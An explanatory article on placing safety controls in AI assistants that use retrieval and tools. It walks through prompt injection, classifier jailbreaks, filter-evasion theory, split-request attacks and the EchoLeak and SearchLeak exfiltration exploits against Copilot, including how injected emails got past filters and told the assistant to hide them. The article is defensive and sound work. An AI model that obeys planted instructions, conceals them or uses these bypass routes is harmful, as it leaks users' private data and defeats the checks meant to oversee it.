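# Where safety controls work best in AI assistants that use retrieval, tools and user permissions

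## What is a grounded AI assistant, and where can a safety control act?

A grounded AI assistant is a program that answers from documents it retrieves or the results of tools it calls, as well as from what its underlying model learned in training. That model is a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained to follow instructions. Ordinary software around the model searches for documents, adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Searching for passages and adding them to the input is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A tool is a function in another program, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word and other office programs, is a commercial example of a grounded assistant.

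A model that only writes text can mislead or offend its reader. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that when the same model is connected to files, email and databases, its errors affect the outside world. A safety control is any measure that makes such harm less likely or less severe. Developers can put controls at several points, called control layers, between the user's question and the answer on the screen. The layers differ mainly in the information available at each.

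### One request, from sign-in to screen

Ana is a fictional employee whose company's assistant can search the staff wiki and her mailbox, send mail from her account and file expense claims. The part that searches follows the design that Microsoft documents for Copilot. After a trip to Lisbon, Ana types: "What is our hotel limit for Lisbon? Please file a claim for my stay and let my manager know."

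To use the assistant, Ana has to sign in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on her phone. The software can then attach her name and access rights to each of her requests. Every later control that uses her identity relies on this step.

Ana's two sentences go to an orchestrator, the program that runs the whole sequence. Microsoft says Copilot's orchestrator coordinates safety checks throughout the process and logs the interaction for audit. Input screening belongs at this point, with a filter or a smaller model looking for forbidden requests or signs of manipulation. It can use only Ana's identity and what she wrote, because no documents have been retrieved yet.

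Next, the orchestrator retrieves the wiki's travel policy and an email from the hotel with a receipt. Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, a service that returns only the emails, chats and documents the signed-in user may open. This layer, access to data, has the best information about who wrote each text, when it last changed and who may read it. At this point, the software can still tell that the policy came from the finance team and the receipt from a stranger. Input screening can run again on the retrieved text.

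The orchestrator then joins everything into one context: the company's standing instructions, Ana's message, the policy page and the hotel's email. The model reads all of it and produces more text. The control that acts at this step is training, which gives the model general habits, such as refusing to help with fraud or distrusting instructions inside documents. The developer finished training the model before Ana asked anything, so the training included nothing about her request. The model receives a label such as "this came from outside the company" only as more text in the context.

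The model first requests a call to file a claim for €412, then another to send a message. The orchestrator runs these calls, and a control can inspect each one beforehand. The tool's name, the amount, the recipient and the rights of the person for whom the call would run are all concrete facts at this layer. Ordinary code can look up whether the recipient is Ana's manager. Each tool's result goes back into the context and the model continues, so an assistant may go through these stages many times before it answers.

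The draft answer tells Ana that the limit is €140 a night, that the claim has been submitted and that her manager has been sent a note. An output filter can block, redact or replace this text. It is the first layer to receive the exact wording Ana would see, but it receives nothing else unless the engineers pass it more. The email has already been sent by this point, so the filter cannot stop it.

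Finally, the application turns the text into a formatted page with links and images. Display controls restrict which addresses that page can contact, because an image link can carry private data to an outside server as soon as the browser loads it. Microsoft (2025) describes this technique when explaining its defences against prompt injection.

| Step in Ana's request | Control layer | Information available there |
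|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | None of its own; supplies identity to the others | Who is asking |
| Prompt | Input screening | Who is asking and what she typed |
| Retrieval | Access to data | Who is asking; each text's author, date and permitted readers |
| Model | Training | The whole context, as one run of text |
| Tool call | Tool calls | The tool, its arguments, the user's rights |
| Draft answer | Output filtering | The wording of the answer |
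| Display | Display | The links, images and code in the answer |

These differences limit what any one layer can catch. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an assistant into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This holds for layers with separate trust boundaries, and engineers can reduce the problem by passing information between layers, such as giving the output filter Ana's identity and the list of retrieved documents. Chu also observes that filtering inputs and outputs covers a model that takes in one text and returns another, but not one that keeps memories and calls tools.

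### Four kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is harmful content. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, gives the example of a customer service tool that someone coaxes into producing offensive text. Ana's assistant would fail this way if it drafted a threatening message to a colleague. Anyone who reads the response can see the harm, so this is an output-shaped risk, one that lies in what the response contains or in what it does when a program displays or runs it.

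Disclosure to the wrong person is different because it depends on who reads the answer. Suppose Ana asks about her team's budget and the answer includes a colleague's salary, taken from a spreadsheet that someone shared too widely. The sentence is accurate and polite, and it is a breach only because it went to Ana instead of someone allowed to see the salary, such as the payroll manager.

An unwanted action may leave no trace in the assistant's answer. The assistant could file the Lisbon claim twice, or send the note to another employee with the same surname as Ana's manager. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a worse case. An organisation gives an AI agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. When a malicious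 insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

The assistant can also give a wrong or outdated answer. The finance team lowered the Lisbon hotel limit to €120 in the spring and nobody updated the wiki, so the assistant quotes the wiki accurately but gives Ana the wrong limit. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list this among the trust problems of retrieval, since systems often treat retrieved text as evidence even when it is outdated. The salary and hotel limit answers are both context failures, which are responses that look acceptable alone but are wrong for this user, purpose or moment because of the text the model was given. Three of the four examples from Ana's office can happen without an attacker.

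### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Attackers can cause these failures through prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recounts in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. In practice, it means planting text in material the assistant reads so that the assistant follows someone other than its user or operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the attacker is a third party to the conversation. Microsoft also uses the term for direct injection, where the user is the attacker, and reserves "indirect" for text that arrives in a web page, an email or a tool result. Jailbreaking is different and usually means persuading a model to break its own safety rules, though an injection may try to do this too.

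*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve an interview. In Ana's case, the hotel's email would contain a line in white type asking the assistant to forward her latest messages about pay.

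The name recalls SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database can never run the data. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which text is instruction and which is data. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can manipulate into using them. On this view, a designer can reduce the risk and the damage but cannot remove the weakness.

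OpenAI holds a similar view. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. It reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine follow-up about restructuring. The email says the assistant has full authorisation and tells it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT with one user request, though that figure describes one attack on one product at one time. The email contains no telltale phrase for a filter to match, so a screener would have to judge whether the story was true.

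A successful injection can lead to data theft when an assistant has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Ana's assistant has all three because it can read her mailbox, receives messages from anybody, and can send mail. Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on named products between April 2023 and June 2025, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

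The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. An injected instruction to file a false expense claim can do harm without access to private data or a way to send data out. In OpenAI's wider framing, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). Filing claims and deleting records are both sinks.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

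If Ana's company allows the assistant to send mail only to addresses in the staff directory, it has a deterministic control, because program code enforces the rule and gives the same verdict on the same facts, whatever has influenced the model. A classifier that estimates whether incoming email contains an injection is a probabilistic control, because it relies on a trained model's judgement and errs at some rate. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees" but concedes that they do not exist for every purpose; detecting an injection deterministically is still an open research problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend deterministic controls wherever a designer can state the security property outside the model. In their example, the model may propose a database query, but a validator and a policy engine should decide whether it runs.

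The guarantee covers only what the rule checks. The directory check stops Ana's mail from reaching a thief outside the company, but it doesn't stop a salary list from going to the wrong colleague. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which calls the two families symbolic and neural guardrails, warns that some work aiming at deterministic protection still uses a language model to write or apply the rules, and so remains probabilistic.

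### What "effective" means

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For assistants with tools, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set a pattern that later studies reuse. It pairs 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking environments with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. After each run, code inspects the state of the environment to check, for example, whether money was transferred. *AgentDojo* avoids using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too. It also reports benign utility, the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack, and utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the assistant completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

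Attack success rates can depend heavily on how success is defined. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, scored the same 258 recorded attack runs twice. Counting an attack as successful whenever the assistant used the tool the attacker wanted gave a rate of 21.7%. Checking the tool's arguments as well, such as the address on an email, gave 1.2%. Ana's note to her manager and a leak to a thief both use the mail tool, so the first rule cannot distinguish them. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also considers timing, counting an attack as successful if the defence detects it only after the harm has occurred.

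A low attack success rate against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a defence works because, as Debenedetti and colleagues observe, it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack. An adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence, is a harder test, and defences that do well on fixed lists have often failed it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) specifies an attacker who knows the policy in force, optimises text against it, forges labels of origin where possible and tries to persuade the user to approve the action.

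An attacker can also improve the odds of success just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that when *p* is 1%, 90 attempts raise that chance to about 60%. The formula does not apply to an attacker who learns from each failure.

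The same paper argues that the attack success rate combines compliance, severity and the attacker's effort into one number. Its tests used small open models, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but the scoring problem is general. Attacks that translated requests into rarely used languages scored 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English. Severity needs its own measure because a leaked lunch menu and a leaked payroll each count as one success.

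A control can also improve security by stopping the assistant from doing its work. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cyber security, tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another version, only 2 attacks succeeded and the assistant completed 22 ordinary tasks, so the protection did not require the larger loss. A fixed pattern-matching rule stopped every attack, but the assistant then finished only 18 of 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 with no guard. *CounterSteer* (2026) rejects as a defence any zero attack rate that comes from refusing to act.

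False alarms, in which the control blocks or flags a legitimate request, are the part of this loss that users notice. When Shaw had a second model review every tool call of a frontier assistant, the share of harmless tasks that failed to go through rose to 11.5%, with no gain in security. However, only one of 43 attacks had succeeded without the reviewer, so there was little room for improvement. The rest of the loss is the money and time that each check takes, and the demands on the user's attention. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* records both the monitor's overhead and how often a system asks the user for approval.

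### The order of running and the order of building

Controls run in the order of Ana's request, from sign-in to display, but a company need not build them in that order. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that live filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if its access to tools is too broad, and that stopping an action beforehand is often safer than filtering afterwards because some actions cannot be undone. On that reasoning, Ana's company should decide whether the assistant may write to outsiders at all before it chooses a filter to inspect the messages, even though input screening runs before any mail is sent.

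Microsoft similarly advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, to consider the risk while designing the system, and to grant only the minimum privileges, for a short time. It treats the user's confirmation of risky actions as the last line of defence. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against systems that check access at start-up and then rely on the stored result, because an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. Developers should therefore build the rule about Ana's outgoing mail near the start of the project, and the system has to apply it at every call.

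Training doesn't fit neatly into either order. It takes effect in the middle of the request, but the developer completes it before the company's project begins, and a company that rents a hosted model can seldom change it. The company can still decide which model to rent, what that model may read, and what actions its output may trigger.

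## Why not simply check the answer before the user sees it?

An output filter is one of the easiest controls to add. It sits between the model and the screen, works with both rented and owned models, and requires no change to the company's documents or tools. It also stops some harms better than any earlier control could. Its main weakness is that it receives text, sometimes late, with little or no information about who asked for it and what has already happened.

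### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filters scan the draft answer for strings that look like a card number or a password, or for words on a block list. *Safety (Responsible AI)*, Google Cloud's guide for developers using its Gemini models, describes a service that can redact such strings, mask them or replace them with stand-in values. Google Cloud warns that the service adds delay and can block too much.

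A trained classifier is a model that scores text for categories such as hate speech and harassment. It can flag an insult even if it contains no word on a blocklist. The developer sets a threshold for each category, and a lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Google Cloud notes that its own classifiers allow little adjustment beyond that threshold, so a company can't use them to enforce its own rules.

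For such rules, developers can use a second model as a judge. They write the policy in ordinary language, for example "do not recommend a competitor's hotel", and a small, cheap model checks whether the draft complies. This adds a model call to every answer. The same planted text that altered the assistant's answer can also alter the judge's verdict.

Other filters check the answer against its sources. AWS's *Output Safety and Content Filtering* describes models that compare a response with verified material, which in a grounded assistant would naturally be the retrieved documents. If Ana's draft gave the Lisbon hotel limit as €410 when the wiki lists €140, the check would catch the error. But the €140 limit is outdated, and the check would pass it because it matches the wiki.

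All of these filters suit risks where the harm is in the text itself. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether the user obtained them through role play, a translated prompt or a planted email, so the filter only has to recognise the instructions, while input screening has to recognise the trick used to get them. The filters are also separate programs, so an attacker who has bypassed the model's safety training still has to get past them.

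### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the strongest evidence for this kind of control. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that extract detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate example prompts and answers for each kind. They added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. At every token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that probability passes a threshold.

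The best-known results come from two versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted one that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Anthropic then tested an improved version on a prepared set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%, refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. Some of those jailbreaks targeted classifiers specifically, but a prepared set cannot adapt to the system's replies as a person can.

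Much of the protection came from checking the prompt. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human attacks, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, but these figures don't show how it would have performed alone.

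*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from attacks that had beaten the earlier design. In one, the attacker tells the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer. In another, the attacker splits a forbidden question across the functions of a program and asks the model to reassemble it. The team replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and uses it as context to score the answer as the model writes.

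Red-teamers, people paid to test a system by attacking it, then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The team recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half as high, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about one time in four if the two designs were equally strong. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find against the exchange classifier. The only one took 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the old pair.

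The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the team arranged the checks in a cascade. In the final version, every exchange is scored by a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe adds very little compute. A larger classifier reads the exchange only when the probe's score is high, and the system then combines the two scores.

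| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as Claude Opus 4 itself. The system's vulnerability rate is based on a single flaw, which testers found in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. None of those testers found a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain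 Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an automated attack that got past the deployed classifiers on three Claude models with little loss of capability. A well-trained filter therefore makes misuse slower and harder while adding few refusals and little computing, but a determined attacker can still get through. These tests also cover only a narrow field in which the content is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

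### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A refusal rate of 0.05% may seem needlessly strict until one works out what a higher rate does to a large service. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful answers and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless answers. The share of alarms that are right is

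95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

More than 99 of every 100 blocked answers were fine. This is because the base rate, the share of all answers that are harmful, is so low. If one answer in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, the same filter would be right in about 49% of its alarms. A vendor's accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform in a particular company, and false alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones for a staff assistant that rarely produces anything harmful.

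Better detection hardly helps, because even if a filter caught all 100 harmful answers, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%. Cutting that rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms and raise the share of correct alarms to about 16%.

A cascade can tolerate a high false-alarm rate at its first stage because an alarm there leads only to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, while the whole system refused 0.05%, or roughly one refusal for every 110 escalations. The action that follows an alarm also matters, since masking a harmless order number that looks like a card number annoys the user less than withholding the whole answer.

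### What the wording leaves out

Making the filter more accurate would not solve the problem of the salary in Ana's budget answer. A filter that receives only the sentence "Your colleague earns €61,400" has to treat Ana and the payroll manager alike. If it masks every salary, the payroll manager can't use the assistant for her work, and if it masks none, Ana learns her colleague's pay.

If engineers also give the filter Ana's identity and the list of files she may open, it becomes a late access check. By then the model has already read the spreadsheet, and the filter has to work out which file each sentence came from. A check before retrieval is simpler because it tests whether a user may open a file, without interpreting any prose.

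Tracing a sentence to its source is difficult because models reword what they read. A pattern that finds "€61,400" may miss "a little over sixty-one thousand". It would also miss "about a fifth more than you", which Ana can convert to a rough figure using her own salary. She could also ask for the team's total pay before and after her colleague joined, then subtract one from the other, and she might be allowed to see both totals.

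Paraphrase also helped the attackers in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The two main strategies in the most successful reports were rewording a forbidden question until it seemed innocent and requesting very long answers, which gained points from the automated grader because of their length. The team suspects many of these long answers were less useful than their scores implied.

### What theory says about filtering

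*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case of rewording. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, to its own answer. The user can undo the transformation, but the filter cannot determine which one the user chose. The paper also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded, since its recipient can decode it.

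The proof starts with a filter that permits some texts and forbids others. One can pair permitted texts with forbidden ones, and that pairing is a reversible transformation. Any permitted answer might therefore encode a forbidden one, so a consistent filter would have to forbid it too. The filter can then only permit everything or permit nothing. For example, a user in Ana's office might tell the assistant to represent each pay band by a dish, so that "soup, salad, soup" encodes a payroll table.

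This result applies to a filter that judges meaning from the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to a filter that also reads the prompt, where the instruction about soup and salad would appear. That is the theoretical case for the exchange classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues' "food flavorings" attack is a practical example of the problem it addresses. Disguise also makes the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that fragmented the request and obscured the answer. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could devise one that reduces accuracy less.

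Reading the prompt doesn't solve every problem. Glukhov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code how it will behave. No filter can therefore identify every malicious program that a model might write. They concede that the theorem describes idealised computers with unlimited memory, but virus scanners face a similar problem in practice. They recommend treating this as a security problem and controlling which users and sources can reach which data and tools. A developer could also restrict the assistant to answers approved in advance, but this would make it much less useful.

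Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask what a filter can do when it has less computing power than the model it guards. Their main theorem concerns prompt filters. It relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed number of steps and that extra computers cannot speed up. One such puzzle is to compute

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, where *n* = *p* × *q*,

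by squaring the number *r* again and again, *t* times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. An attacker who chose the primes *p* and *q* knows a shortcut. Anyone else has to carry out all *t* squarings. The attacker uses the result as a key to encrypt a harmful request, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

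The theorem shows that such a model can exist. The paper constructs a model that searches its prompts for puzzles, behaviour it describes as contrived. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a fast prompt filter can protect every possible model.

For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient output filter can tell the new model's harmful answers from the original's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model and also reads the prompt, as an exchange classifier does. The proof depends on the assumption that neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard of harm while running, as when an answer's harm appears only in its consequences. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

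They note that output filters are trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise in the text. The theorem is therefore compatible with a filter that catches threats or card numbers, but it rules out any general guarantee against plans whose damage shows only later. Their conclusion is also limited to filters outside the model, so it does not cover Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe, which reads the model's internal computations. However, nobody has proved that such probes are reliable.

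### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

A user can also get around the filter by splitting a forbidden request into permitted ones, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. In their example, someone requests each function of a ransomware program in a separate, unrelated conversation and then assembles them. Even a filter that permits only two different answers can leak any text one bit at a time, if the user has the model use one answer for 0 and the other for 1. The ransomware method requires knowing how the parts fit together, so it is less useful to a novice.

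*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the idea to assistants with tools. It contains 253 harmful tasks, each split into three to nine steps, with an average of six. Three guard models checked whether each step looked innocent, without seeing the original task or the neighbouring steps. Splitting an attack does not necessarily make it less effective either. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a weaker model solved none of the tasks on its own. When it broke them down turn by turn and sent the pieces to a stronger model, the two together solved 64%. The stronger model solved 44% when it received each task whole.

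A monitor that tracks earlier requests can work only if it can identify which ones belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who spread a task over accounts that the service cannot connect. They built 91 tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They considered a monitor usable if it refused at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. Checking draft answers would not help, because an answer contains no information about who will later combine it with others.

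Ana's company is better placed to stop a split attack than the provider of a public chatbot with free accounts, because she has to sign in and the software can link her requests. Sun and colleagues agree that a monitor can stop a split attack when it can group all the requests that make up the attack. Coworkers who pool their answers outside the system would still be hard to detect.

### Text already read and actions already taken

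Most assistants stream their answers, showing each part as the model writes it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) explains that waiting to check the complete answer delays the service, while showing text immediately lets the user read harmful content before the system withdraws it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes. By default, the system holds back each portion of text until the filter has scanned it. In the asynchronous mode, it sends text at once, scans in the background and blocks whatever follows the first violation, but it cannot mask sensitive information. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* similarly recommends streaming only for low-risk uses where speed matters. Showing a rude sentence for a second may do little damage, but Ana could read a salary in that time.

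Researchers are trying to stop harmful answers earlier. *From Judgment to Interference* trains a monitor on 29,000 prompts and answers with labels for individual tokens, and halts an answer when the number of harmful tokens reaches a limit. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its monitor to estimate where a partial answer is heading, and reports more timely stops and fewer misses than a comparable monitor that waits for the violation. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) runs a small classifier at a few checkpoints, but users may still see some harmful text. Bugs in the surrounding software can also let text through. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

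Holding back the text until it has been checked solves the streaming problem if users are willing to wait, but it doesn't undo tool calls that have already run. If a filter blocks the draft that confirms Ana's expense claim, the claim has still been filed, and Ana may file it again because she received no confirmation. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that output checks in its developer kit run only on the agent that produces the final answer, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Developers have much less research to guide them on securing tool actions than on securing what the model reads. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on the security of such systems and found that 66% dealt with attacks on what the model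 reads, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% with the actions it takes.

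## What can go wrong when an answer is displayed, saved or run?

Even if a filter checks every word in time, it checks the answer as something for a person to read. Often another program processes it first. A browser turns the answer into a page, a background service opens the file that contains it, an interpreter runs it as code, or a database executes it as a query. An answer that seems harmless to a person can still do damage when one of these programs acts on it, sometimes before Ana has looked at it.

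### How text becomes an action

A web page contains the addresses of its pictures, and the browser requests each picture from the server at its address when it displays the page. Whoever writes an address can add words or numbers to the end, and the server can record them. Suppose planted text causes Ana's assistant to write an image address that ends in her colleague's salary. Ana's browser then sends the salary to the server's owner, and Ana sees at most a broken picture. An ordinary link can send data the same way, but only if she clicks it. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it needs no click or other mistake by the victim.

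A saved document can contain the same kinds of address. Even if Ana never opens the trip report the assistant saved for her, cloud storage services automatically open new files, for example to index them or make previews. If one of those services follows a link in the report, the request comes from the provider's servers, so security software on Ana's laptop cannot block it.

Assistants also write short programs to add up figures or draw charts. They usually run this code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks the code can reach. Code that can reach the internet can send the data out itself, without a picture or a link.

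These failures can happen without an attacker. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to correct the hotel's name on her last expense claim. The model writes an update command but leaves out the condition that limits it to her claim, so the database changes the hotel on every claim in the company. A spreadsheet may also treat a booking reference that begins with an equals sign as a formula.

Addresses, file links and commands follow strict formats, so ordinary code can inspect them. Deterministic controls should work better on them than on prose. Microsoft 365 Copilot had several such controls, but researchers found five ways around them between January 2025 and August 2026.

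### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, built a working attack on Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, retrieval added the email to the model's context, and the model followed instructions planted in the email. It collected the most sensitive details it could find and put them into a web address in its answer.

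Microsoft had three controls in the way. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack passed each of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text. The email read like a request to a human colleague, and the classifier let it through.
- A redaction step removed outside links from the draft answer. It recognised the usual notation for a link but missed a second notation that the display software also accepted.
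- A content security policy, a list of the servers from which a page may load images and other material, told the browser to refuse the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave the victim no clue to where the broken picture came from.

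The classifier made an error of the kind expected from a probabilistic control. The other two controls were deterministic, and both worked exactly as written. The redaction rule's list of forbidden notations was incomplete. The content policy ensured that the browser would contact only approved servers, but not that the data would stay inside them.

Microsoft made some early repairs in April 2025 and finished the fix on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips the second link notation and embedded images from outside content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the United States' National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, according to SC Media's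 *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

EchoLeak was unusual because it needed no click from the user. Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from a production system. Willison's list of similar attacks on named products goes back to April 2023, and EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers.

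### SearchLeak and the check that finished too late

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the data security company Varonis, described another attack route, which needed one click. Copilot's enterprise search accepts a query inside the address of a link, and Copilot treated that query as instructions to follow as well as words to look up. Clicking the attacker's link therefore had the same effect as typing the attacker's request into the search box. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that look for suspicious addresses were unlikely to block it. After the click, Copilot searched the mailbox, calendar and files with the victim's access rights.

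Microsoft had anticipated that an answer might contain an image or other active content. Its software wrapped the answer in a marker that tells the browser to show everything inside as plain text. This would have stopped the browser from loading the image, but the software added the marker only after the model had finished writing. Copilot was streaming its answer, and the browser displayed each part as it arrived. The browser requested the image as soon as its address appeared, so the data had left before the software added the marker.

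Programmers call this a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. A browser requests an image far sooner than Ana could read a streamed sentence, and nobody can take the request back. Varonis advises developers to treat streamed text as untrusted and to clean it when they display it.

The page's content security policy should still have stopped the request, but it allowed all addresses belonging to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a service that fetches a picture from any address to analyse it, so Bing could relay the request, as Teams had in EchoLeak. In the demonstration, the attack stole only an email's title, but titles often contain one-time security codes.

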